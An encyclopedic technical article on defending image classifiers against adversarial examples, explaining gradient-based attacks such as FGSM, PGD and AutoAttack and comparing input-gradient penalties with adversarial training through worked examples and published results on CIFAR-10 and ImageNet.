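# Input-gradient regularisation and spectral normalisation for adversarial robustness

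## How a network's slope determines its sensitivity to small input changes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Input-gradient regularisation and spectral normalisation train neural networks to resist such changes. Both are based on the idea that if a network's output changes slowly as its input changes, a small alteration should not be enough to change its classification. Input-gradient regularisation adds a training penalty that grows with how steeply the network's error rises around each training input. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can amplify a change in its input, which limits the steepness of the network as a whole.

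Most of the research uses image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They started with photographs that AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change to each that would produce a chosen wrong label. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals, but AlexNet labelled all the published ones "ostrich". Random noise is much less effective. When the same group added so much noise to handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset that a person could hardly read them, about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes with roughly a sixteenth of that noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero.

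### The attacker's budget

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, x, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A colour image from the CIFAR-10 benchmark is 32 by 32 pixels, so its list has 3,072 numbers. The attacker adds to x a perturbation δ, a list of the same length, whose size cannot exceed the perturbation budget ε.

The size of an input change is commonly measured with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. RobustBench, the public leaderboard from which *VanillaBench* (2026) drew its robust models, has CIFAR-10 rankings for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and an ℓ∞ ranking at 4/255 for ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move all 3,072 values by about 3% of their range at once.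 An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker move one value by half its range, or all of them by about 0.009 each. Neither norm matches human perception well, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out, but each defines exactly what the attacker may do, and a robustness figure means very little without a norm and a budget.

### From the slope of the loss to the damage an attack can do

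The network computes a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin is the highest logit minus the second highest. Training also requires a loss, which measures how wrong the network is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which converts the logits to probabilities that add up to one and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero.

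Ordinary training uses the derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's weights. The input gradient, g, holds the weights fixed and takes the derivatives with respect to the input values instead, one for each pixel value. It says how fast the loss would rise if that value went up a little. For a small perturbation, the change in loss is then roughly the sum of slope times change over all the input values:

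L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

The attacker wants the largest sum that the budget permits. An ℓ∞ budget lets each input value change independently by up to ε, so the attacker does best by raising each value with a positive slope by ε and lowering each value with a negative slope by ε. Each term becomes ε|gᵢ|, and the total is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, which is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. An ℓ2 budget limits the length of the whole change to ε, so the attacker does best by moving straight along the gradient, and the total is ε times the gradient's ℓ2 norm.

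Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) show in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, to first order, an attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the input gradient. This is the dual of the norm used to measure the attack, so it is ℓ1 for ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ2 for ℓ2 attacks. They also explain that random noise has little effect because the contributions of individual input coordinates to the change in loss have mixed signs and mostly cancel, whereas an attacker chooses every sign so that they add up.

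*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) turned the ℓ∞ calculation into an attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM computes the input gradient once, then moves each pixel value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient component. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, it changed GoogLeNet's label for an ImageNet photograph. With ε = 0.25, it raised a simple linear classifier's error rate on MNIST to 99.9%.

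Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are sensitive to small input changes because they have many inputs. If a linear unit has n inputs and weights of average size m, an ℓ∞ attack shifts its output by εmn, which grows with n even though no single input moves by more than ε. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the growth rate to √n, because standard initialisation makes individual weights smaller in proportion to 1/√n. Doubling an image's width and height would therefore double the shift. They proved this for common architectures at the start of training and found in experiments that the dependence persists afterwards, though strong regularisation weakens it.

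The estimate above treats the loss as a straight line near x. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, turn it into an upper bound by adding an error term equal to the most the loss can exceed that line within the perturbation budget. Findings differ somewhat on how large this term is in practice. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the first-order part dominates, while *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more bending along the FGSM direction than along random ones.

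### A linear classifier with two inputs

For example, a classifier with two inputs, weights (3, 4) and a constant b computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b. It predicts one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. If an input's score is 1, an attacker must move the input far enough to bring the score to zero.

In ℓ2, the score falls fastest when the input moves directly against the weights. The weight vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the score falls by 5 for each unit of distance, and the boundary is 1/5 away. The perturbation that reaches it is (−0.12, −0.16), which lowers the score by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. In ℓ∞, the attacker lowers both inputs equally, so the score falls by 3 + 4 = 7 for each unit, and the boundary is 1/7 away. Zhao gives the general rule that the distance is the absolute score divided by the dual norm of the weights. These distances are exact for a linear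 classifier. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) shows, with a one-line proof for each, that no smaller perturbation can change the prediction.

Doubling a linear classifier's weights and constant doubles both its slope and its score, so the decision boundary stays where it was. A smaller slope therefore improves robustness only if the margin doesn't shrink by the same proportion.

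The loss in this example also shows that the first-order estimate becomes less accurate as the budget grows. If the positive class is correct, the cross-entropy loss at score 1 is 0.313 and its input gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 1.88. For an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, the estimated worst-case rise in loss is 0.0188 and the true value is 0.0193. For a budget of 0.1, the estimate is 0.188 and the true value is 0.241. The estimates are too low because the loss curves upwards as the score falls.

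### A small slope at the data, or a bounded slope everywhere

The linear classifier has the same slope at every input. A deep network does not, and here the two families of defence part ways.

A network has many outputs, so its slope is described by a matrix called the Jacobian, which contains the derivatives of all the outputs with respect to all the inputs and has one row for each logit. A matrix can stretch some directions more than others. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.5) triples the length of a vector along the first axis and halves it along the second. These factors, 3 and 0.5, are the matrix's singular values. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector in ℓ2. The weights (3, 4), treated as a matrix with one row, have a spectral norm of 5, the same 5 that determined the ℓ2 distance above.

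The Jacobian describes the network at one input, while the Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains that, for a differentiable function with a single output, this constant equals the largest gradient length at any input. A network with a constant of at most 1 is called 1-Lipschitz, and its output never changes by more than its input does.

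Nobody can check every pair of inputs to find a network's steepest slope, but one can compute an upper bound on it from the weights alone. When one function feeds into another, the Lipschitz constant of the combination is at most the product of the two constants. A linear layer's constant in ℓ2 is the spectral norm of its weight matrix. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1. So in a plain network of linear layers and ReLUs, the slope of the whole network is at most the product of the linear layers' spectral norms.

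Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, distinguish limiting a network's sensitivity around a specific input from limiting it globally. Input-gradient regularisation is a weak form of local control because it directly lowers the slope only at the training points. Proving robustness for one input would need a bound on the slope throughout a ball around that input, and a network can be nearly flat at the centre of the ball but steep near its edge. The lower slope also may not carry over to new inputs, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues noticed a striking gap between gradient sizes on training images and on test images.

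Spectral normalisation works on the weights, so its bound holds at every input, including those that never appeared in training, but the bound is loose. Ten layers that each have a spectral norm of 2 give a bound of 1,024, though the slope at real images may be far smaller. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that such bounds can grow exponentially with depth while the network's actual gradients stay much smaller. Forcing the product of the norms down to a useful size also restricts the network in regions where no image will ever lie. An input-gradient penalty therefore restricts the network less but provides a weaker guarantee.

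### Attacks, adversarial training and proofs

Researchers test whether either method works by attacking the trained network. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

A single FGSM step trusts the straight-line estimate over the whole budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

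xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection that returns the image to the allowed set. For an ℓ∞ budget, Π clips each value to within ε of the original. Attackers often run PGD from several random starting points, because one failed run is weak evidence that no adversarial example exists.

Adversarial training uses the same attack as a defence. It looks for the weights that minimise the average worst-case loss within the budget, in practice by running an attack on each batch of training images and updating the weights on the perturbed versions. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack for this purpose. They restarted it 100,000 times around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggested that a better gradient-based attack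 would be hard to find. Their CIFAR-10 network reached a robust accuracy of 46%, which was high for its time. Researchers have since judged gradient penalties and spectral constraints by comparing them with adversarial training.

PGD can still overrate a defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when the network is very confident. Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

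- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses cross-entropy;
- the same algorithm with a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which does not depend on the scale of the logits;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's scores and no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published deterministic models, and for all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack but 0% against the second attack. The network of Mądry and colleagues did much better, at 44%. RobustBench now uses AutoAttack for its rankings. Untested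 claims of robustness from before 2020 deserve some suspicion.

Even AutoAttack can miss adversarial perturbations, because it only searches for them. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction, so it also holds against future attacks. Adversarial training provides no certificate because it only approximates the worst case. A bound on the Lipschitz constant can provide one because it limits how quickly the scores change, so a prediction with a large enough margin cannot flip within the budget. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that being robust and being certifiable are independent properties. A network may resist every attack even if there is no way to prove it, while a linear classifier can always be certified, though possibly only against perturbations too small to matter.

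A certificate also does not guarantee that the prediction is correct. Certified robust accuracy therefore counts only the test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that are proven robust over the whole budget. It is a lower bound on the true share of inputs that are safe at that budget, while robust accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

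## Penalising the input gradient during training

Gradient penalties are about two decades older than the discovery of adversarial examples. In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (1991), Drucker and Le Cun proposed double backpropagation, a training algorithm they hoped would help networks read characters they had not seen in training. They reasoned that a small change in the input should not change the output much, so they added to the usual loss a term that depends on the network's Jacobian. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992), they reported significant improvements on several architectures and test sets, especially for architectures that already performed very well. The method also produced smaller weights than ordinary training, so the neurons spent more time in the linear part of their range.

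Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested the idea as a defence against attacks. The paper that introduced an earlier defence, defensive distillation, had mentioned double backpropagation as a possibility, but Ross and Doshi-Velez knew of no analysis of how well it worked. They replaced the original quadratic loss with cross-entropy and minimised, over the training images,

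L(x) + λ‖g‖₂²

Here g is the input gradient, ‖g‖₂ is its ℓ2 norm and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For years, penalties of this kind gave less robustness than adversarial training, but *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports near state-of-the-art robustness on ImageNet from a penalty on unperturbed images alone.

### Deriving the penalty from the worst case

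Adversarial training minimises the worst loss within the perturbation budget, and a first-order estimate turns that worst case into a penalty. Let G be the dual norm of the input gradient. With a hard budget of ε, the loss after the attack is then roughly

L(x) + εG

Minimising this expression approximates adversarial training, with a formula in place of the search for a perturbation. The penalty is the plain dual norm and its weight is the budget. (Finlay and Oberman print the weight as the reciprocal of the budget, but this must be a slip, because a larger budget would then mean a weaker penalty.)

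Double backpropagation squares the norm, and Finlay and Oberman show how the square can arise. They point out that a hard budget fixes a single scale: an image may have no adversarial example within ε but have one just beyond it. So they let the attacker move any distance r, at a cost of r²/(2a), where a larger value of a makes distance cheaper. If the loss were a straight line, the attacker's net gain would be

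rG − r²/(2a)

This is largest at r = aG, where it equals aG²/2. G is squared because a steeper loss gives the attacker a larger gain per unit of distance and also makes it worthwhile to move further.

Real losses also curve. If C is the largest upward curvature of the loss at any input, the loss can exceed its straight-line estimate by up to ½Cr², and the net gain is at most

rG + ½Cr² − r²/(2a)

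If a is less than 1/C, the penalty on distance outweighs the curvature, and this expression has a maximum of (λ/2)G², with λ = a/(1 − aC). If a is 1/C or more, the expression grows without limit and the bound is useless. Finlay and Oberman therefore train on the average of L(x) + (λ/2)G².

The two-input classifier with weights (3, 4) assigns the positive class a probability of 0.731 at a score of 1. If the positive label is correct, the loss falls by 0.269 per unit of score, so the input gradient is −0.269 times (3, 4) and its ℓ2 norm is 1.345. The loss curves most at a score of zero, where C = 6.25, so a must be less than 0.16. With a = 0.08, λ is 0.16, twice its value without curvature, and the penalty is 0.145. The attacker's true best net gain is 0.130, achieved by moving the input a distance of 0.2, exactly to the decision boundary. Ignoring curvature would give an estimate of only 0.072.

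Nobody calculates a or C in practice. Finlay and Oberman absorb both into λ and try different values, so the condition on curvature could fail unnoticed. Their proof also assumes that the network and the loss have continuous second derivatives, but the networks in their main experiments used ReLUs, whose slope jumps at zero. The derivation is a good reason to penalise the squared dual norm, but it doesn't guarantee that a network trained this way will withstand attacks of any particular size.

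The plain and squared norms also weight the training images differently. With the plain norm, reducing G by 0.1 lowers the penalty by the same amount whether the loss around the image is steep or nearly flat. With the squared norm, the same reduction lowers the penalty by an amount roughly proportional to G, so training concentrates on the images where the loss is steepest and largely ignores those where it is already nearly flat.

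### One training step with double backpropagation

An ordinary training step has a forward pass, which runs an image through the layers to get the loss, and a backward pass, which uses the chain rule to work out how the loss depends on each layer's weights. A gradient penalty complicates this because the penalty is itself a derivative, and the optimiser needs to know how it changes with the weights. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, breaks the calculation into four passes:

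1. The forward pass computes the activations and the loss.
2. The backward pass carries the derivative of the loss back through every layer to the pixels, which gives g and therefore the penalty.
3. The "backward-backward" pass differentiates the calculation in step 2. It starts at the pixels and runs towards the output.
4. The "forward-backward" pass differentiates the calculation in step 1, because step 2 used the activations from it. It runs from the output back to the first layer and completes the weight gradients.

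The small classifier shows why steps 3 and 4 are both necessary. Its squared gradient norm is (1 − p)²(w₁² + w₂²), where p is the probability of the correct class. The weights affect this norm directly through the sum of squares, which step 3 accounts for, and indirectly through p, which step 4 accounts for.

Etmann measures computation by counting applications of a layer's linear map or its transpose, since these take most of the time in a convolutional network. With L layers, double backpropagation needs 4L − 1 of these operations. Ordinary training needs 2L − 1, because its backward pass can stop before the pixels. For a ten-layer network, that is 39 operations instead of 19, so the penalty roughly doubles the computation.

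ReLU networks raise a further difficulty because their logits are piecewise linear in the input. Small changes to the input do not change the Jacobian unless a ReLU switches on or off. If small changes to the weights also left the penalty unchanged, its gradient would be zero and the optimiser could not reduce it. Etmann shows that the Jacobian does vary with the weights inside each linear piece, so training can proceed. The penalty still jumps when a ReLU switches, but averaging over a batch of images smooths the jumps, and Etmann found that they caused little trouble in a toy experiment.

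### Estimating the gradient norm from two losses

Finlay and Oberman considered double backpropagation too slow for large networks. Their alternative estimates the slope by taking a short step uphill and measuring how much the loss rises. If d is the input gradient divided by its ℓ2 norm, and h is a small step size, then

‖g‖₂ ≈ (L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h

Each training step begins with a forward and a backward pass at x, which give the direction d. The program then computes the loss at a second image, x + hd. It squares the estimate above, multiplies it by λ, adds the result to the ordinary loss and backpropagates the total to the weights.

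During this last stage the program treats d as a constant, so it never differentiates a derivative. Holding d constant introduces no first-order error, because d is the direction of the largest slope, which equals the norm of g, and so a tiny change in d has no first-order effect on the slope.

By Etmann's measure, finite differences don't obviously save work. The forward and backward passes at the two images take 4L − 1 layer operations, the same as double backpropagation, or more if the program repeats the backward pass at x. Finlay and Oberman still found their method about 10% faster on networks sized for MNIST and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks, probably because it uses only ordinary passes, which software handles efficiently, and doesn't have to record the backward pass to differentiate it.

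On CIFAR-10, training took 2.1 hours without any defence, 5.2 hours with the penalty, and 10.8 to 12.1 hours with adversarial training using seven attack steps per batch. On ImageNet, the penalty increased training time from 20 hours to about 33 on four consumer graphics cards. The abstract and introduction rightly present these savings as a main attraction of the method, since large-scale adversarial training on ImageNet then required dozens or hundreds of processors.

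In the two-input example, the exact gradient norm is 1.345. The uphill direction is (−0.6, −0.8), and a step of 0.01 along it lowers the score from 1 to 0.95. The loss rises from 0.3133 to 0.3270, which gives an estimate of 1.369. The estimate is too high because the loss gets steeper along the step. The excess is approximately half the step size times the curvature along the step (4.92). With a step of 0.1, the estimate would be 1.608, almost 20% too high.

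A network trained with finite differences can therefore reduce its penalty by making its loss flatter or less curved. Finlay and Oberman consider this an advantage because their robustness bound requires both a small gradient and a small error in the straight-line estimate. But the effect is limited to one direction and a distance of h. They set h to 0.01, a fiftieth of the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10, so the penalty would miss a loss that turns sharply upwards further out. Where the loss curves downwards along d, the estimate is too low and the penalty is weaker than the exact one. Other methods penalise curvature explicitly.

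To defend against ℓ∞ attacks, Finlay and Oberman replace d with the signs of the gradient divided by √N, where N is the number of input values (3,072 for CIFAR-10). The squared estimate is then the squared ℓ1 norm divided by N, so λ = 1 means something different for the two norms. Ross and Doshi-Velez also leave out the factor of ½ in Finlay and Oberman's objective. Comparing values of λ between papers therefore requires checking the formulas.

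### Penalising the outputs instead of the loss

The loss gradient is convenient because it summarises the whole network in a single vector. For cross-entropy, it is a weighted sum of the rows of the logit Jacobian, where each weight is the predicted probability of a class minus its label (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others). When the network is confident and correct, these weights are all close to zero, so the gradient is too, even if the logits change steeply with the input.

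This can make the penalty misleading. Multiplying the small classifier's weights and constant by ten doesn't move its decision boundary, but it raises the score from 1 to 10 and reduces the norm of the loss gradient from 1.345 to 0.0023, even though the slope of the score increases tenfold. Ross and Doshi-Velez also tried a penalty that doesn't depend on the correct label. They replaced the label with equal probabilities for all classes before taking the gradient and called the result "certainty sensitivity". In the same example, this penalty grows with the weights because the network's predictions move further from equal probabilities.

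Penalising the logit Jacobian removes the dependence on confidence. The usual measure is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of the Jacobian's entries. Etmann notes that Sokolić and colleagues used it in 2017 to enlarge the margin and improve generalisation. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) used it to defend against adversarial attacks, applying it in a short extra phase after normal training.

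Penalising the full Jacobian takes a lot of computation because it has one row for each class, and each row needs its own double backpropagation. For a network with ten layers and ten classes, a direct implementation takes 309 layer operations per step, compared with 39 for the loss gradient. With ImageNet's thousand classes, it takes about 29,000. Etmann found a way to share one of the passes between classes for piecewise linear activations such as ReLU, but this saves at most about a third of the operations.

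Hoffman and colleagues (2019) avoid most of the computation with random projections. They draw a random unit vector with one entry per class, use it to combine the rows of the Jacobian into a single vector, and take that vector's squared length. On average, this squared length times the number of classes equals the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm. For example, the Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.5) has a squared Frobenius norm of 9.25. A random combination of its rows has a squared length between 0.25 and 9, with an average of 4.625, and doubling that average gives 9.25. A single draw may be far off, but the errors average out over many images and training steps. In a ReLU network, one projection takes about as much computation as penalising the loss gradient. Etmann adds that the length of such a random combination is a lower bound on the Jacobian's spectral norm.

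The Frobenius norm of the Jacobian also counts changes that raise all logits equally, which are irrelevant to robustness because a prediction changes only when one logit overtakes another. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) derived formal robustness guarantees that depend on differences between logits, and their "cross-Lipschitz" penalty adds up the squared lengths of the differences between the logits' gradients for every pair of classes. If two logits have gradients (5, 0) and (5, 1), the squared Frobenius norm is 51, but the difference between the gradients is (0, 1), which has a squared length of 1. Up to a constant factor, the cross-Lipschitz penalty equals the squared Frobenius norm after subtracting the average row from every row, which removes only the part of the Jacobian that moves all the logits together.

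*DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) penalises each layer separately. For each neuron, the penalty multiplies the squared length of the incoming weight vector by the squared slope of the activation function at the current input. It sums these products over the neurons in each layer, then averages the sums over the layers. The result is the average squared Frobenius norm of the individual layers' Jacobians. Under ReLU, whose slope is always 0 or 1, the penalty becomes ordinary weight decay applied only to active neurons. It can be calculated during a forward pass, which avoids double backpropagation, and Martnishn's implementation adds only a short function and one line to the training loop.

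The drawback of a layer-wise penalty is that it ignores how layers can compensate for one another. The whole network's Jacobian is the product of the layers' Jacobians, and this product may be small even when the factors are large, if one layer shrinks the directions that the previous layer stretched. A layer-wise penalty discourages such arrangements even though they don't harm robustness. Martnishn argues, conversely, that a network can have a well-behaved overall gradient and still contain unstable layers, which an input-gradient penalty would not detect, but adversarial robustness depends on the change in the final output.

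Martnishn compared DREG with five alternatives in 960 training runs on small fully connected networks. DREG averaged 76.7% test accuracy, compared with 76.4% for an input-gradient penalty and 76.3% for no regularisation. The advantage over the input-gradient penalty was statistically significant but small, and it provides little evidence about robustness to attacks because none of the runs included adversarial perturbations. The noisy version of MNIST had noise in the training labels, not the images. Martnishn warns against extending the results to adversarial settings.

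### Training on noisy or attacked images

Some training methods act much like a gradient penalty without calculating one. Finlay and Oberman cite a result of Bishop (1995) that training on inputs with added Gaussian noise is equivalent to penalising the squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient. The equivalence is approximate and holds only for small noise. The first-order effect of the noise averages to zero, because upward and downward changes are equally likely. To second order, noise with variance s² in each input value raises the average loss by s²/2 times the sum of the loss's curvatures along the input axes.

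Noise therefore penalises curvature directly and the squared gradient only indirectly. In the two-input example, the curvatures add up to 4.92. The squared gradient norm is 1.81 when the positive label is correct and 13.36 when the negative label is. If the classifier's probability of 0.731 is accurate, the positive label is correct for 73.1% of such inputs, and the average squared gradient norm is 0.731 × 1.81 + 0.269 × 13.36 = 4.92, the same as the total curvature. Noise of variance s² then has the same effect on average as the penalty (λ/2)‖g‖₂² with λ = s².

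The agreement depends on accurate probabilities, and a network that fits its training labels almost perfectly gives inaccurate probabilities on the training set. If the small classifier gave every correct training label a probability of 99%, the noise term would be 99 times the squared gradient. Noise would keep flattening the logits long after the gradient penalty had become small.

Input noise and Jacobian penalties can also affect training differently. In *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025) study networks with one hidden layer and data that vary mostly along one direction. They show that the update to the first layer's weights consists mainly of two simple components, one driven by the network's current errors and the other aligned with the data's dominant direction. Input noise can strengthen the first component, whereas a Jacobian penalty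 can strengthen the second. Their theory covers shallow networks and individual gradient steps, so it isn't clear how much of this applies to deep image classifiers.

Training on attacked images has a more direct connection to the penalty, because an attack has a first-order effect that doesn't average out. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of the loss at the clean image and the loss at its FGSM-perturbed version. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues substitute the first-order estimate for the attacked loss and obtain

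½L(x) + ½L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + (ε/2)G

For small budgets, this form of adversarial training approximately penalises the unsquared dual norm of the input gradient, with weight ε/2. FGSM corresponds to the ℓ1 norm, and a single-step ℓ2 attack to the ℓ2 norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues identify the ℓ2 case with double backpropagation, although Ross and Doshi-Velez's version squares the norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also note that Lyu and colleagues discussed the connection in 2015 but did not compare the two methods experimentally.

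*Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) reaches the same equivalence from a different starting point. It distinguishes the average gradient norm over the data from the maximum, which corresponds to the Lipschitz constant. To defend against attacks, it penalises the average. It interprets this penalty as the one implicit in one-step adversarial training and implements it by modifying that procedure.

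Finite differences make the similarity between input-gradient regularisation and adversarial training especially clear. The image x + hd in Finlay and Oberman's method is what a single-step ℓ2 attack of size h would produce. Both methods compute the loss at the clean image and at the perturbed one, and hold the perturbation fixed while updating the weights. Adversarial training averages the two losses, while the finite-difference penalty squares their difference and divides by h². Training attacks also normally use the whole perturbation budget, whereas h can be much smaller.

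The equivalence between adversarial training and the gradient penalty weakens as the budget grows. In the two-input example, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, adversarial training adds 0.0097 to the clean loss and the corresponding gradient penalty adds 0.0094. With a budget of 0.1, they add 0.121 and 0.094 respectively. The gap widens because the loss at the attacked image also depends on how the loss curves between the original image and the attacked one. PGD-based adversarial training differs even more from the penalty because it recomputes the gradient at every step and can follow changes in its direction within the budget, while an exact gradient penalty uses only the gradient at the original image.

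## Measured robustness of gradient-penalised networks

Gradient penalties looked about as effective as adversarial training in the first tests, but those tests used weak attacks. Adversarial training did better against stronger attacks and still does, although a 2024 experiment narrowed the gap on ImageNet to less than five percentage points.

### Early tests with transferred attacks

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained a small convolutional network on three greyscale image datasets: MNIST digits, house numbers from street photographs (SVHN) and letters in many typefaces (notMNIST). They compared an undefended network, a gradient-penalised one, one with defensive distillation and one adversarially trained with FGSM at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They attacked every network with FGSM examples computed on each of the four. An attacker without access to the target's weights might try a transferred attack,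 which is computed on one network and used on another.

At large perturbation budgets, the penalised networks were the most resistant to adversarial examples computed on the other networks. Adversarially trained networks sometimes did slightly better at budgets up to 0.3, the budget used in their training. But the penalised networks did poorly on examples computed on themselves, and those examples fooled all the other networks equally well. Ross and Doshi-Velez concluded that the penalty gives at least as much robustness as adversarial training, but their results support this only for transferred attacks. All their accuracy figures also come from single-step attacks. On SVHN, a network trained with both the penalty and adversarial training did best against direct attacks and against examples from undefended networks, but no network withstood examples from a penalised one.

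Ross and Doshi-Velez ran stronger attacks, but accuracy became hard to interpret because many of the altered images looked like the wrong digit. So they showed 11 people 30 altered images each and asked which digits seemed most plausible. All the images had made a network predict the attacker's chosen digit. For MNIST images made to fool the penalised network, people chose the attacker's digit 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the undefended network and 0% for the distilled one. For SVHN, the figures were 46.3%, 40.0% and 1.7%, respectively.

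If an attacker has to turn a 3 into something that people read as an 8, the network has arguably made no mistake. The evidence that gradient penalties have this effect on attacks is thin. A broader measure also counted images where people found the attacker's digit plausible or recognised no digit. On that measure, the differences between the penalised and undefended networks had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08. The test left out adversarially trained networks, so it can't show whether the effect is specific to gradient penalties.

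### Finlay and Oberman's comparison on CIFAR-10

Finlay and Oberman used stronger attacks and made a more direct comparison. They trained ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 random test images with PGD and three other methods, one of which uses no gradients. For each image they kept the smallest perturbation any attack found. The penalised networks in this table used the squared ℓ1 norm of the input gradient.

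| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.36% | 70.82% | 98.94% | 2.06 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.45% | 24.92% | 70.41% | 5.22 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02% | 18.47% | 58.69% | 5.15 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 6.17% | 16.80% | 53.90% | 10.82 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 16.33% | 22.86% | 46.02% | 12.10 |

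At 8/255, the better penalised network misclassified 58.69% of the images, almost 13 points more than the best network, which was adversarially trained at that budget and misclassified 46.02%. But the penalised network had a much lower clean error and took less than half as long to train. Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as ahead by about 5%, which is the gap to the network adversarially trained at 2/255.

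The network adversarially trained at 2/255 outperformed the penalised one on clean images and at both budgets, which makes the penalised network's lower clean error less impressive. In these results, the penalty's only clear advantage over adversarial training is speed.

For ℓ2 attacks, Finlay and Oberman measured the average distance to the nearest adversarial example. A strong squared ℓ2 penalty gave 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the best adversarially trained network. This is not much of an advantage, because the adversarial training had used ℓ∞ attacks and the penalised network's clean error had risen to 20.31%.

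The ImageNet experiments included no adversarially trained network for comparison, because training one would have taken too long. The strongest penalty reduced the error at 2/255 from 90.21% to 52.79%, but the error at 8/255 was still 95.93%. These are top-5 errors, which count a prediction as wrong only if the correct label is missing from the network's five highest-scoring classes. The more usual top-1 error would have been higher.

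Finlay and Oberman also estimated upper limits on the error from the size of the gradient and the curvature of the loss. For the better penalised network on CIFAR-10, the estimated limit was 55.30% at 8/255, but attacks produced an error of 58.69%. The method estimates curvature from samples, so it can miss the worst case. They acknowledge that it fails on some images, and their paper's claim of "theoretical certification" is too strong.

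### A penalised vision transformer on ImageNet

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba went back to a plain ℓ1 penalty and tried it on a more modern network. They used Swin-B, the base-sized version of the Swin Transformer, an image classifier that divides a picture into patches and computes how they relate to one another. They started from a network that had already learned ImageNet in the ordinary way and trained it for another 100 epochs, or passes through the dataset. The training images had the usual augmentations but no adversarial perturbations. The objective was

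0.8 L(x) + 1.2 (ε/σ)‖g‖₁

Here ε is 4/255, and dividing it by σ = 0.225 converts it to the scale of the network's input pixels. The hard-budget derivation gives (ε/σ)‖g‖₁ the same weight as the loss, but this objective gives it 1.5 times that weight.

For comparison, they adversarially trained the same architecture with three PGD steps per batch at 4/255, using what was then the best available recipe for ImageNet. These are the accuracies on clean images and under AutoAttack:

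| Training of Swin-B | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the penalised network had 92% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy and slightly better clean accuracy. The gap in robust accuracy almost disappears at smaller budgets, though Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that adversarial training at a smaller budget might have done better there. Training with the penalty took 1.85 seconds per batch, about 63% of the 2.94 seconds for adversarial training, while ordinary training took 0.75 seconds.

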